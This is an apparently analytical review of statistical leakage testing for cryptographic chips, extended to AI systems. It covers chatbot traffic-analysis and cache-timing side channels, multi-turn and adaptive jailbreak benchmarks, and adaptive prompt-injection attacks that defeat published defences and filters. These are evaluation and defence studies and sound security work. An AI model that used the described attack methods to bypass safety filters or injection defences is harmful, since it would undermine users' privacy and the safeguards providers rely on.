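| Effect size | Power with 10,000 traces (level 3) | Power with 100,000 traces (level 4) | Traces needed for 95% power |
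|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.516 | nearly 1 | about 32,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.072 | 0.352 | about 520,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.036 | nearly 52 million |

Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on three ordinary devices to find out which effect sizes matter in practice. The smallest effect they measured where an attack recovered part of the key was about 0.04. Other researchers have broken masked hardware using up to 500 million traces, which implies much smaller leaks, so Whitnall and Oswald also considered effects of 0.001. At that size, a level 4 test misses the leak more than 96% of the time.

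The standard is more likely to detect leakage when a device leaks in many places, since the tester has to find only one of them. In one example, 30 of 1,400 points leaked with an effect of 0.04. Even with the repeat run, a level 3 test had a 93% chance of catching at least one, and a level 4 test was almost certain to. With effects of 0.001, the chances were 2% at level 3 and 3% at level 4.

The standard also produced far too many false alarms. It kept the repeat run but relaxed the threshold, which raised each test's chance of a false alarm from about 0.001% to 5%. The chance that two runs both give a false alarm at a particular point, in the same direction, is 0.05 × 0.025, or 0.125%. The chance of at least one such coincidence is about 53% over 600 points and about 98% over 3,000, and real traces are often longer than that. Whitnall and Oswald concluded that a laboratory that followed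 the standard exactly would fail practically every device, however secure.

One recommended method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With this correction, a tester needs about 81,000 traces to find a single leaking point among 1,000 for an effect of 0.04, and about 130 million for an effect of 0.001.

Better statistics can't help with leaks that nobody looked for. Software engineers use "coverage" for the share of a program that their tests have exercised, and Whitnall and Oswald applied the idea to chips. They suggest asking:

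- Has the tester checked every intermediate value that the chip computes?
- Has the tester allowed for every form of leak? Some circuits leak the values themselves and others leak the change from one value to the next, and the leak may not affect the average.
- Has the tester checked every place in the trace, including every relevant combination of points?
- How much of the input space has the tester sampled? AES with a 128-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of key and message, and some may leak more than others.
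- Has the tester considered every side channel, including timing, temperature, light and sound as well as power and radio emissions?

The 2016 standard does poorly on most of these. A laboratory can satisfy it with one key, one fixed message and a few target values, without combining two points. Whitnall and Oswald want laboratories to report these gaps, along with their tests' error rates and the smallest effect they could have detected. They also warn against treating the number of traces in a test that finds no leak as a measure of the device's strength. An attacker who knows where to look may need far fewer traces than a tester who has to look everywhere.

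### Passing the test and breaking the chip

*How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (Standaert, 2018) presents a device deliberately designed to be trivial to break but hard to catch with a t-test. It does this with a masked design that processes all its shares at once.

For example, suppose a secret bit is split into four shares and the power draw reveals how many of them are 1. The secret is the XOR of the shares, so it is 0 if that number is even and 1 if it is odd. With hardly any noise, an attacker needs only one trace to read the secret.

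A t-test finds no difference between the two secrets until the fourth order. If the secret is 0, the number of 1s is 0, 2 or 4, with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. If the secret is 1, the number is 1 or 3, with equal probability. Both distributions have an average of 2 and a variance of 1, so first-order and second-order tests can't distinguish them. A third-order test can't either, because both are symmetric. A fourth-order test subtracts the average from each reading and raises the result to the fourth power, which gives an average of 4 if the secret is 0 and 1 if it is 1. But fourth powers vary a lot from trace to trace, so the test needs many traces, and it needs more as the designer adds shares. Moradi, Richter and colleagues, summarising Standaert's work in *Leakage Detection with the χ2-Test*, note that with more than eight shares, a test of this kind could need millions of traces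 to detect a leak that an attacker can exploit with one.

The chip in this example has too little noise for masking to work, and a good designer would avoid that. But a tester can't tell from the t-test whether the designer did. Standaert concludes that a t-test can help establish how many observations an attacker must combine, but that the level of security also depends on the noise, which has to be measured separately.

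Something similar happened to a real software version of AES published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. It combines two kinds of masking with shuffling, which means doing steps in a random order. A TVLA-style assessment found no leakage in up to 100,000 traces. Bronchain and Standaert then broke it with fewer than 2,000, as Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues describe in *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*. They attacked each protection separately, recovering one mask in full and most of the shuffled order. Then they pooled the remaining leakage across many points in the traces and intermediate values. This left fewer than 2³² candidate keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try.

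These attackers had the source code, and while preparing the attack they could see the random numbers that the chip used for its masks. Azouaoui and colleagues say that the attack becomes much harder without either advantage. Still, the source code was public, and a certifier can't assume that attackers will never study a copy of the device that they control.

### Better detectors

Moradi and colleagues proposed adding a chi-squared test, which compares whole distributions instead of averages. The tester sorts the readings at one time point into bins, counts how many traces of each kind fall into each bin, and checks whether the counts differ more than chance would explain. In the four-share example, readings for one secret fall into bins 0, 2 and 4 and readings for the other fall into bins 1 and 3, so a few dozen low-noise traces would be enough to tell them apart.

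The chi-squared test works best on one time point. If the tester sorts traces by several points at once, the number of bins multiplies and most are nearly empty. When the noise is high, the t-test may need fewer traces. Moradi and colleagues therefore recommend running both. If the chi-squared test finds a leak first, they treat this as a warning that the device may have too little noise or that its shares may interact.

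Neither test pools evidence from different points. If 100 independent points each leak just enough to raise t by 1 on average, there is only about a 2% chance that any of them will cross 4.5. But their squared t-values would add up to about 200, compared with about 100 for a chip with no leak, which would almost never reach 200 by chance. Bronchain, Schneider and Standaert proposed a test of this kind in *Multi-Tuple Leakage Detection and the Dependent Signal Issue*. It is valid only if the points are independent, and they found that points often aren't independent in practice. An older method, Hotelling's T² test, allows for correlations between points but needs heavy computation on long traces. Both tests compare averages, so against a masked device the tester still has to multiply points together first. Bronchain and colleagues found that no single test was best for every kind of leak.

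Another approach is to detect leaks with a neural network. In *DL-LA*, Moos, Wegener and Moradi trained a network on traces from two fixed messages, then used it to sort new traces into the two groups. If it sorts 51% of 100,000 new traces correctly, the chip leaks, since guessing would reach that score less than once in a billion attempts. The tester doesn't need to align the traces or decide which points to combine. In nine case studies with masking and other protections, the network outperformed both the t-test and the chi-squared test. In one of them, the older tests found no leak, even in versions that combined several points, while the network found it using half the traces. However, Moos and colleagues state that they don't claim the method is better in general or misses fewer leaks.

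Chowdhury and Oswald (2026), in *Multivariate Leakage Detection*, compared detectors on software and hardware versions of three ciphers, with and without protection. Giving the neural network more traces did not reliably make it miss fewer leaks. This is a serious defect in a certification test, because a tester can't fix a weak result by collecting more data. Some other methods that combine points found nothing in some scenarios. (The methods listed in the University of Klagenfurt's *Multivariate Leakage Detection* (2026) code repository include Hotelling's test and a simplified version of it.) The most reliable choices were one-point tests with a proper correction for the number of tests, and distance covariance, which can detect many kinds of dependence across several points at once.

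The one-point tests did well in the newest comparison, even though in theory they can miss everything. I think this is most likely because real masked devices often have flaws that let shares leak together, for example when one share overwrites another in a register.

*Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) reports on 3 million traces recorded from masked AES code running on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. A plain first-order t-test showed a leak immediately, and a neural network detector confirmed that the protections were not enough.

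Neural networks can also produce false alarms. *Is it Really Broken?* (Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a reported attack on a public set of traces from masked and shuffled AES. The attack worked by the usual measures and ranked the correct key first. But the network had learned nothing from the power traces and had instead exploited a bias in the data, in which some intermediate values were more common than others.

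### Attacks that join physical channels

All the tests so far use one physical signal, usually power. Attackers have combined signals for more than twenty years, beginning with an attack that used power and radio emissions together against DES, the predecessor of AES. *Multi-Screaming-Channel Attacks* (Guillaume, Pelcat and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and adds a detailed experiment.

Guillaume and colleagues attacked a chip that has a radio transmitter on the same silicon as its processor. The processor's electrical activity leaks into the transmitter, which broadcasts it over several metres on many frequencies. They treated each frequency as a separate channel, attacked each one, and averaged the scores the attacks gave each possible key byte.

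An attack of this kind ranks the possible keys by likelihood, and the attacker tries the most likely first. The researchers' desktop computer could try about 2³⁹ keys in a day. The first experiment used 20 traces per attack, each an average of ten recordings. With the best of 150 frequencies alone, the correct key was typically around position 2⁵⁰, which would take the computer more than five years to reach. Adding the second-best frequency brought the key to about position 2⁴², and using five frequencies brought it to about 2³⁶, which would take a few hours.

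The gain shrank with each added frequency, probably because the others already contained most of its information. The researchers also recorded these traces through a cable, one frequency at a time. In a more realistic test, they used an antenna 30 metres away and recorded two frequencies at once. Combining the two halved the number of traces needed. The √n rule predicts this for two equal channels with independent noise, since a signal √2 times clearer takes half as many traces. At 15 metres, the combination needed only a third as many traces as the better frequency alone, although each of these results is an average of just five attacks.

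Combining channels did not always help. The leak was inverted at some frequencies relative to others, so averaging the raw signals cancelled it out, and the researchers had to average the scores instead. At 15 metres, more traces eventually stopped improving the result at either frequency, and combining the two didn't overcome that limit. The researchers suspect that neither frequency carried information about some bits of the key. In earlier work that they review, an extra channel sometimes added more noise than information.

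Every useful frequency in these experiments leaked on its own, so combining them pools weak clues rather than reassembling an XOR-style split. A leakage test with enough traces could therefore find the problem one frequency at a time. But if separate attacks on 150 frequencies failed with 20 traces each, that would not justify certifying the chip against an attacker with 20 traces, who could combine the frequencies.

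### The case for a quick test

Goodwill and colleagues, who proposed TVLA, wrote that no standardized testing program can guarantee resistance to all attacks. They wanted a test that takes about six hours, needs no expert operator, and checks whether a manufacturer has taken enough care with a device that needs moderate protection. In their proposal, the tester also reviews the design and the reasons for each countermeasure. If a device limits how many traces an attacker can collect under one key, the tester applies the same limit.

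This is a good defence of the test but not of every use of it. Azouaoui and colleagues distinguish laboratories that look for leaks and then attack from those that only look for leaks. A missed leak is less serious if attacks follow, because they may still succeed. Without them, it can lead directly to a certificate, and the 2016 standard let laboratories skip them. The test result also can't show how bad a leak is. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) contrasts TVLA on this point with attack-based certification, which can measure how often an attack succeeds.

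A leakage test can pass a leaky chip if the test setup is faulty. Goodwill (2017), in *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing*, lists faults such as a disconnected wire, an amplifier left off, and an error that matches each trace to the wrong message. Each produces a flat graph, as a chip with no leak would. He recommends a positive control. The encrypted output is not secret and usually leaks strongly, so the tester should first confirm that the equipment can detect that leak. The tester can also switch off the random number generator, which disables the masking, and check that a leak appears.

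### What carries over to AI

The method applies directly when the AI system is a chip with a secret. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) tested a small neural network on an embedded processor. The secret was one of the network's weights, and shuffling protected it. They replaced the t-test with the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions without sorting readings into bins, and set its threshold to give the same false alarm rate as TVLA's threshold of 4.5. The Anderson–Darling test found leaks that the t-test missed. Using two of the points it identified, they recovered the byte of the weight that gives its rough size.

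Many of the statistical precautions also apply to testing chatbots, including the correction for the number of things tested. The coverage questions need only small changes. The tester would ask which harmful goals, kinds of attack, stages of a conversation and input channels the tests had covered, instead of which intermediate values and time points.

The pass criterion for leakage tests on chips does not transfer to chatbots. A chip's power consumption should not depend on its secrets, so any reliable difference between two groups of power traces is at least suspicious, and testers don't have to judge what the difference means. A chatbot is supposed to give different replies to different prompts, so a difference between two groups of replies is not evidence of a fault until someone decides which replies are harmful, and no formal definition of harm settles that.

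Noise and order are also harder to determine for a language model. A hardware tester can record the same operation a million times, measure the noise, and calculate how many traces are needed to detect a leak of a given size. A tester who repeats one prompt a million times can measure the responses to that prompt just as precisely, but learns little about a differently worded prompt that an attacker may choose. The designer of a masked chip also knows how many shares it uses, which limits how many observations an attacker should need to combine. A language model has no such number in its design, so a tester who has tried all pairs of harmless-looking requests can't use the design to decide whether to test triples.

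The analogy is much closer for an eavesdropper on a chatbot's encrypted traffic. The secret can be a definite fact, such as whether a conversation is about a particular topic, and the eavesdropper can measure packet sizes and times as precisely as a laboratory measures power consumption.

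## Reading AI traffic by packet size, by timing and by both

Chatbots usually stream their replies. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the service sends each token, or a small group of them, as soon as it is ready. TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, hides the text but adds only a fixed amount to its length, so longer tokens make larger packets. The gaps between packets depend on how long the model takes to generate the tokens. An internet provider, or anyone listening on the same café Wi-Fi, can therefore record two signals, packet size and timing, without decrypting anything.

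In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet size and timing reveal what a user asked about. They trained classifiers on size alone, on timing alone and on both, so their results compare one signal with two on the same traffic.

### The experiment

The target question was whether money laundering is legal. McDonald and Bar Or used 100 phrasings of it and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. As background, they also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They added random extra spaces to the prompts so that providers couldn't reuse stored work from an identical prompt. They kept 20 of the 100 phrasings for the final test so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing the traffic from particular wordings.

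They used three kinds of classifier: LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step; and an adapted version of BERT, a pretrained language model.

They scored each classifier by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and AUPRC summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% in this experiment.

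The table shows the LSTM's scores for three of the models.

| Model | Size only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hosted by Lambda | 97.8% | 68.3% | 76.3% |

For Claude 3 Haiku, packet size and timing together were much more revealing than either alone. A tester who allowed each signal a score of up to 85% would have passed Haiku on both and missed an attack that scored 91% by combining them. The other two classifiers also gained at least ten points from the combination, so the gain isn't specific to the LSTM. It is roughly what the pooling arithmetic predicts for two equally strong, independent signals, although that arithmetic uses AUC, a slightly different score.

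For Mistral Large, size alone gave a perfect score to the nearest tenth of a point, so timing had nothing to add.

The Llama result is the strangest. A second signal can't reduce what an ideal attacker learns, because the attacker can ignore it. The LSTM learned badly from the two signals together, while BERT scored 96.8% on the same pair. A tester who ran only the joint LSTM test would have concluded that this service leaked less than Haiku, when it leaked more. A joint test can't replace the simpler tests, so a careful tester would run all of them and report the attacker's highest score. The choice of classifier can matter more than the choice of signals. For Llama 4 Scout, hosted by Groq, the LSTM never scored above 70.0%, while BERT reached 97.6%.

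Haiku is also unusual among the 28 models. Using the best classifier for each set of signals, combining size and timing beat the better single signal by more than one point for only two models, Haiku (11 points) and Amazon's Nova Pro (under 3). For the other 26, testing size and timing separately would have found essentially the whole leak. A tester would still need to measure both, because timing revealed more than size for the three Gemini models.

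### Other secrets in the same traffic

Whether a second signal helps also depends on what the attacker is trying to learn. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models that they ran themselves. They first tried to identify which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, such as code generation or summarization. They were right 49.1% of the time using packet sizes in the reply, 55.4% using timing, and 67.4% using all the reply measurements together. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

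They then tried to identify the model that had written the reply. One family of measurements, which describes bursts of consecutive packets in the same direction, was right 94.2% of the time, and adding all the others raised this only to 95.7%. (A burst has both a size and a duration, so this family is already partly a combination.)

Here too, adding data sometimes lowered accuracy. When Pouryousef and colleagues added measurements of the user's request to those of the reply, accuracy in identifying the kind of prompt fell from 67.4% to 65.1%.

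They also studied teams of AI agents that work on a task together. When all the agents could talk to each other, a classifier given one agent's traffic correctly identified which of ten kinds of task the team was doing in 66.5% of cases. With traffic from up to four agents, this rose to 84.3%. An operator who tested each agent's connection separately would have underestimated what someone watching the whole team could learn.

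### How far the scores carry over

About half the conversations used to compute the Whisper Leak scores were about the target topic. A real eavesdropper would be looking for much rarer conversations, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 background conversations for each target conversation. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that the attack would catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision.

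These projections are weaker than they look. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 background questions, its actual false alarm rate could still be about 1 in 3,900, by the rule of thumb for trials without a failure. An eavesdropper who catches a fifth of the targets has to search 50,000 background conversations for each one caught. A false alarm rate of 1 in 3,900 would then produce about 13 false alarms for each correct hit, a precision of about 7%. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and advise a conservative reading.

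The study also has only one target question, and all the traffic came from the researchers' own machines. Real users' traffic is more varied, which would probably make the attack harder. But an eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations or collect more training data. In a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, all three classifiers kept improving with more data.

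### Padding, batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences against an attacker who uses both packet size and timing. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was very vulnerable and the defences helped it less than they helped most models.

| Defence | Host | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
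| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Random padding adds text of random length to each message. This obscures the size of each token but does not change the timing, and the random lengths partly average out over a long reply. McDonald and Bar Or think the unchanged timing and the averaging explain why so much information still leaked.

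Batching sends several tokens at once, so an eavesdropper sees fewer packet sizes and fewer gaps between packets. In simulations, batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored 99% on them.

Injected packets are fakes sent at random moments between the real ones. They double or triple the traffic. Their effect varied widely. The score from size alone fell from 87.8% to 70.8% for a DeepSeek model on Azure but didn't fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

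Despite the score of 92.9%, McDonald and Bar Or judge that the padded service is probably no longer at practical risk from current techniques. Their projections give this some support. In the main experiment, Azure's unpadded GPT-4o mini had an AUPRC of 93.4%, but the projected precision for an eavesdropper who wanted to catch a tenth of the targets was only 2.3%, or more than 40 false alarms per hit. The judgement depends on the target being rare, however. An eavesdropper who already suspects a particular person has far fewer innocent conversations to search through.

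The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. By October, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes, while some other providers declined and several never replied. Paganini's *AI chat privacy at risk* reports that OpenAI and Azure now add a field of random text to streamed replies, and that Mistral does something similar.

A fix by the provider may not protect people who use the model through another company's website. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed seven common ways to deploy a chatbot and found full padding and batching in only one, the chat sites that large vendors such as OpenAI and Google run themselves. Other companies' websites often receive batched or padded text from the provider, then send it on to the user one token at a time.

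Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by classifying medical conversations into ten topics. On OpenAI's API, which batched tokens, an attack using only the number of tokens arriving together was 11.0% accurate, about the same as guessing. When the attack also used the length of the text, accuracy rose to 73.0%. On a website built on the same API, accuracy was 92.0%. Certifying the provider's API would therefore give little assurance about the privacy of the website's users.

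### Timing leaks from shared caches

An attacker who is also a customer of the service can exploit a different timing leak without eavesdropping on traffic. Many services cache the work of processing a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt starts with the same text, which makes the reply start sooner. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's text and time the reply. A fast start suggests a cache hit, meaning that somebody recently sent that text.

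In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) propose disguising hits as misses. Their system counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, it answers the first at full speed, and from the second rapid attempt on, it delays the start of the reply until a slow miss would have started. It delays every later token by the same amount, because if it delayed only the first token, the rest would pile up and come out in a burst that would reveal the hit.

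Yan and Zhang prove a limit on the advantage of an attacker who combines two signals, the time to the first token and the gaps between later tokens. The advantage is the chance that the attacker answers "hit" when there was a cache hit, minus the chance of answering "hit" when there was a miss. If the distributions of first-token times for hits and misses are at most δ apart in total variation distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, then no test of the whole stream has an advantage above δ. The proof assumes that the delay is active, and that the later gaps reveal nothing more about the cache once the attacker knows the first-token time.

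Yan and Zhang measured δ with one classifier and estimate it at about 0.06, though a better classifier could raise the estimate. They also tested the first-token time and the gaps separately and together. Without the defence, on Llama 3 8B, the first-token time gave an AUC of 0.98, the gaps 0.90 and the whole stream 0.99, so a defence that hid only the first-token time would have left a large leak. With Mirage, the AUCs fell to 0.58, 0.53 and 0.56. On a larger DeepSeek model, the gaps alone still gave 0.63, slightly more than the first-token time at 0.60. This fits poorly with the assumption about gaps, though a difference this small may be noise.

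The guarantee doesn't cover the first undelayed guess, the number of tokens in the reply, leaks through the hardware, or the timing of other requests, which matters a great deal.

A cache hit saves processing time, so the server can start the next request sooner. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, therefore send a request containing a guessed text, queue other requests behind it and time those instead. In one test with a hit of only 16 tokens, timing the first token of the reply to the guess gave an advantage of 0.07, while timing the requests behind it gave 0.987. Even if the reply to the guess looks exactly like a miss, timing the requests behind it still gives an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. The attack can only check whether a text the attacker already has in mind was in the cache, and it is less reliable on very busy servers, which may have deleted the text.

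Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, but it also lets the processor go straight on to the next request, so the same attack would probably work unless Mirage happened to delay the attacker's other requests too. This wouldn't contradict Yan and Zhang's theorem, which is about the reply to the guess.

Hiding the saving with random delays can make replies much slower. To cut the advantage to 0.1 on an otherwise idle server, Sun and Xiao had to add an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on the length of the hit and how the attacker arranged the requests.

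They also prove that customers within the service's rate limits can't gain any speed from each other's text if they can learn nothing about it. Their definition of security covers everything customers can observe after the guess, including the timing and content of all their later requests, their bills and any refusals. If the service allows a small leak ε, the benefit a customer gets from text written by k other accounts is at most proportional to kε. A provider could still save computation without any leak, but it would have to keep the whole saving for itself.

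These theorems exclude mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which processing time can depend on the content. Sun and Xiao also did not measure any commercial service. They recommend separate caches for groups of users that need protection from one another. Commercial services already separate caches by organization, workspace or account, but a reseller may serve many unrelated people through one account, and only the reseller knows which of them should have separate caches.

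## Single prompts compared with conversations and adaptive attackers

Unlike an eavesdropper on encrypted traffic, who can only listen, someone who wants a chatbot to give harmful advice can talk to it, and may get further than a tester who sends one prompt and scores the reply. The attacker can continue a conversation over several turns, make many separate attempts, and use what they know about the system to choose the next attempt. Most studies that compare narrow tests with wider ones change more than one of these factors at once, so a higher success rate doesn't by itself show which one mattered.

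### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang of the networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single prompts and conversations. They sent 30,090 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. In the conversations, the attacker could rephrase a refused request, play a role or escalate gradually. Single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. The table shows eight of the models.

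| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 performed almost the same on single prompts, but in conversations GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5.

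The three Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova Lite and Nova Micro failed a little over twice as often on single prompts as in conversations, and Nova 2 Lite failed more than four times as often. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-prompt failure rate of the 15 models but the lowest failure rate in conversations. A buyer who relied only on the conversation results would have picked it as the safest model and missed that a third of the single prompts worked against it.

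In principle, an attacker who can hold a conversation should never do worse than one limited to a single prompt, because they can send the one prompt that works and stop. The Nova results therefore reflect how Cisco ran the test. Its multi-turn attacks probably made little use of the techniques these models are weak against. The classifier that did worse on packet size and timing together than on size alone is a similar case. A wider test covers a narrower one only if the testers also try the narrower attacks.

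The two tests did not have equal budgets. Each model received 2,006 single prompts but only about 466 multi-turn attacks, in about 97 conversations, and a multi-turn attack can use several messages. The techniques and topics differed too. Conley and Chang describe their comparison as not causal, and it can't show how much of GPT-5.4's ninefold increase came from the extra turns. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the largest gaps, since 466 independent attacks give a margin of error of at most about 4.5 percentage points. (Attacks in the same conversation may not be independent, which would widen the margin.)

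Cisco also sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers believe that models can't protect themselves. In its announcement of the study, it argues that protection has to move outside the model, and says the findings will inform its own product, AI Defense. Conley and Chang did not recheck the success labels that Cisco's testing process had produced. They did prominently report the Nova results, which don't fit the idea that conversations are always more dangerous. They tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product might add.

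### Conversation length, budgets and judges

A more informative test would pursue the same harmful goals through single prompts and through conversations, with one attempt each. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports such a comparison, in which conversations succeeded more often than single prompts and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, it groups its conversations by how many turns a successful attack needed, so the set may favour attacks that had already worked. The single prompts came from an automatic generator, and a better generator might have narrowed the gap.

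*M2S* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Single prompts condensed from existing multi-turn attacks often worked as well as the original conversations or better. The content of the conversations seems to have mattered more than their division into turns. But somebody had to find those conversations first, so the result doesn't show that testers can do without them.

An attacker's budget can matter as much as the attack's format. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published multi-turn jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse) on the same 159 harmful goals. Each attack first ran with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. The second run limited every attack to ten exchanges, didn't allow restarts after a failure, and used three judges to check the results instead of the one that each attack normally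 used. The table shows the share of goals that each attack achieved against GPT-5.

| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, all three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

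Chain of Attack appeared strongest at first, largely because it had more chances and a lenient judge. Foot-In-The-Door would have succeeded almost as often with a smaller budget, but most of its successes no longer counted when all three judges had to agree. A developer who tested GPT-5 with one of these attacks could have reported a success rate of 81% or 8%, depending on the attack, the budget and the judge.

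With the smaller budget and all three judges, XTeaming and Crescendo were the two best attacks on each of the four models compared. Both write each message in response to the model's last reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Replacing Crescendo's message writer with one from another attack usually lowered its success rate substantially. This suggests that reacting to replies helps, though the message writers also differ in other ways.

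### Learning from failed attempts

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated several of these effects more directly. They wrote 21 scenarios in which an AI system does a job while an attacker controls part of what it reads. In one, the system decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. A language model plays the attacker and gets up to 15 rounds. It sees its earlier attempts, the defending system's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The defending system has no memory of earlier rounds, so the rounds are separate attempts by an attacker that learns, not one long conversation.

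Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests. After one round, the attacker had succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. By round 15, it had succeeded in 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) Across all three defenders, the rate was 0.3% after one round, 5.1% after five, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen. The rate was still rising when the test stopped, so a test with 30 rounds would probably have found more failures.

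The near-zero starting point is partly a result of the design, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to favour ones where successful attacks emerge over several rounds. An attacker that knew it had only one chance might also have used it differently.

We can't tell from these totals whether the attacker learned or eventually got lucky. Three first-round successes in 945 contests are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, and at that rate at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 13% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in three scenarios. All the attackers had 15 attempts, but only some could see their earlier attempts and the replies. Those attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the others succeeded in none. Even without two doubtful successes, in which the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired,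 the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

They also compared a defender that started afresh each time with one that kept the whole conversation, using the same attacker instructions for both. The attacker's success rate was 57.4% against the first and 31.5% against the second. When they also rewrote the instructions to suit a continuing conversation, the rate fell to 14.8%. So a longer conversation can help the defender, perhaps because a model that sees five suspicious requests in a row is more likely to refuse the sixth. However, this experiment used only one attacker model and three scenarios.

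An attacker may be able to get around a defender's memory by opening a new chat. A test of long conversations alone would then miss the more effective attack, and so would a test that reset the model after every message and also kept the attacker from learning.

How much extra attempts help an attacker depends on the target. Anthropic measured how often adaptive prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 when it worked as a coding agent. (A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email.) *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes the success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% after ten attempts and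 99% after a hundred. The lower measured rates suggest that some attacks were much harder to carry out than others. Assuming independence would overstate the risk after a hundred attempts by about 36 percentage points, but using the single-attempt rate would understate it by about 58.

### Twelve defences and the tests they had passed

The attackers in those experiments faced models with few added protections. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked 12 published defences, and how developers had originally tested those defences helps explain why so many failed.

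Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the text so that the model can tell which to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools such as email and online banking, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds wording that its developers optimized against earlier attacks and other automated ones. An adaptive attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

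Another three defenses train the model on examples of attacks. Meta SecAlign's developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96%. They also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers and succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ.

Four more are filters, separate models meant to recognize malicious text. Developers trained at least three of them on harmless prompts mixed with known attacks. PIGuard failed 71% of the time, and the other three failed more than 90% of the time.

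The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on a hidden check. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and treats the input as malicious if the model fails. When its developers tested it against simple adaptive attacks and a standard automated attack, it missed almost none, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

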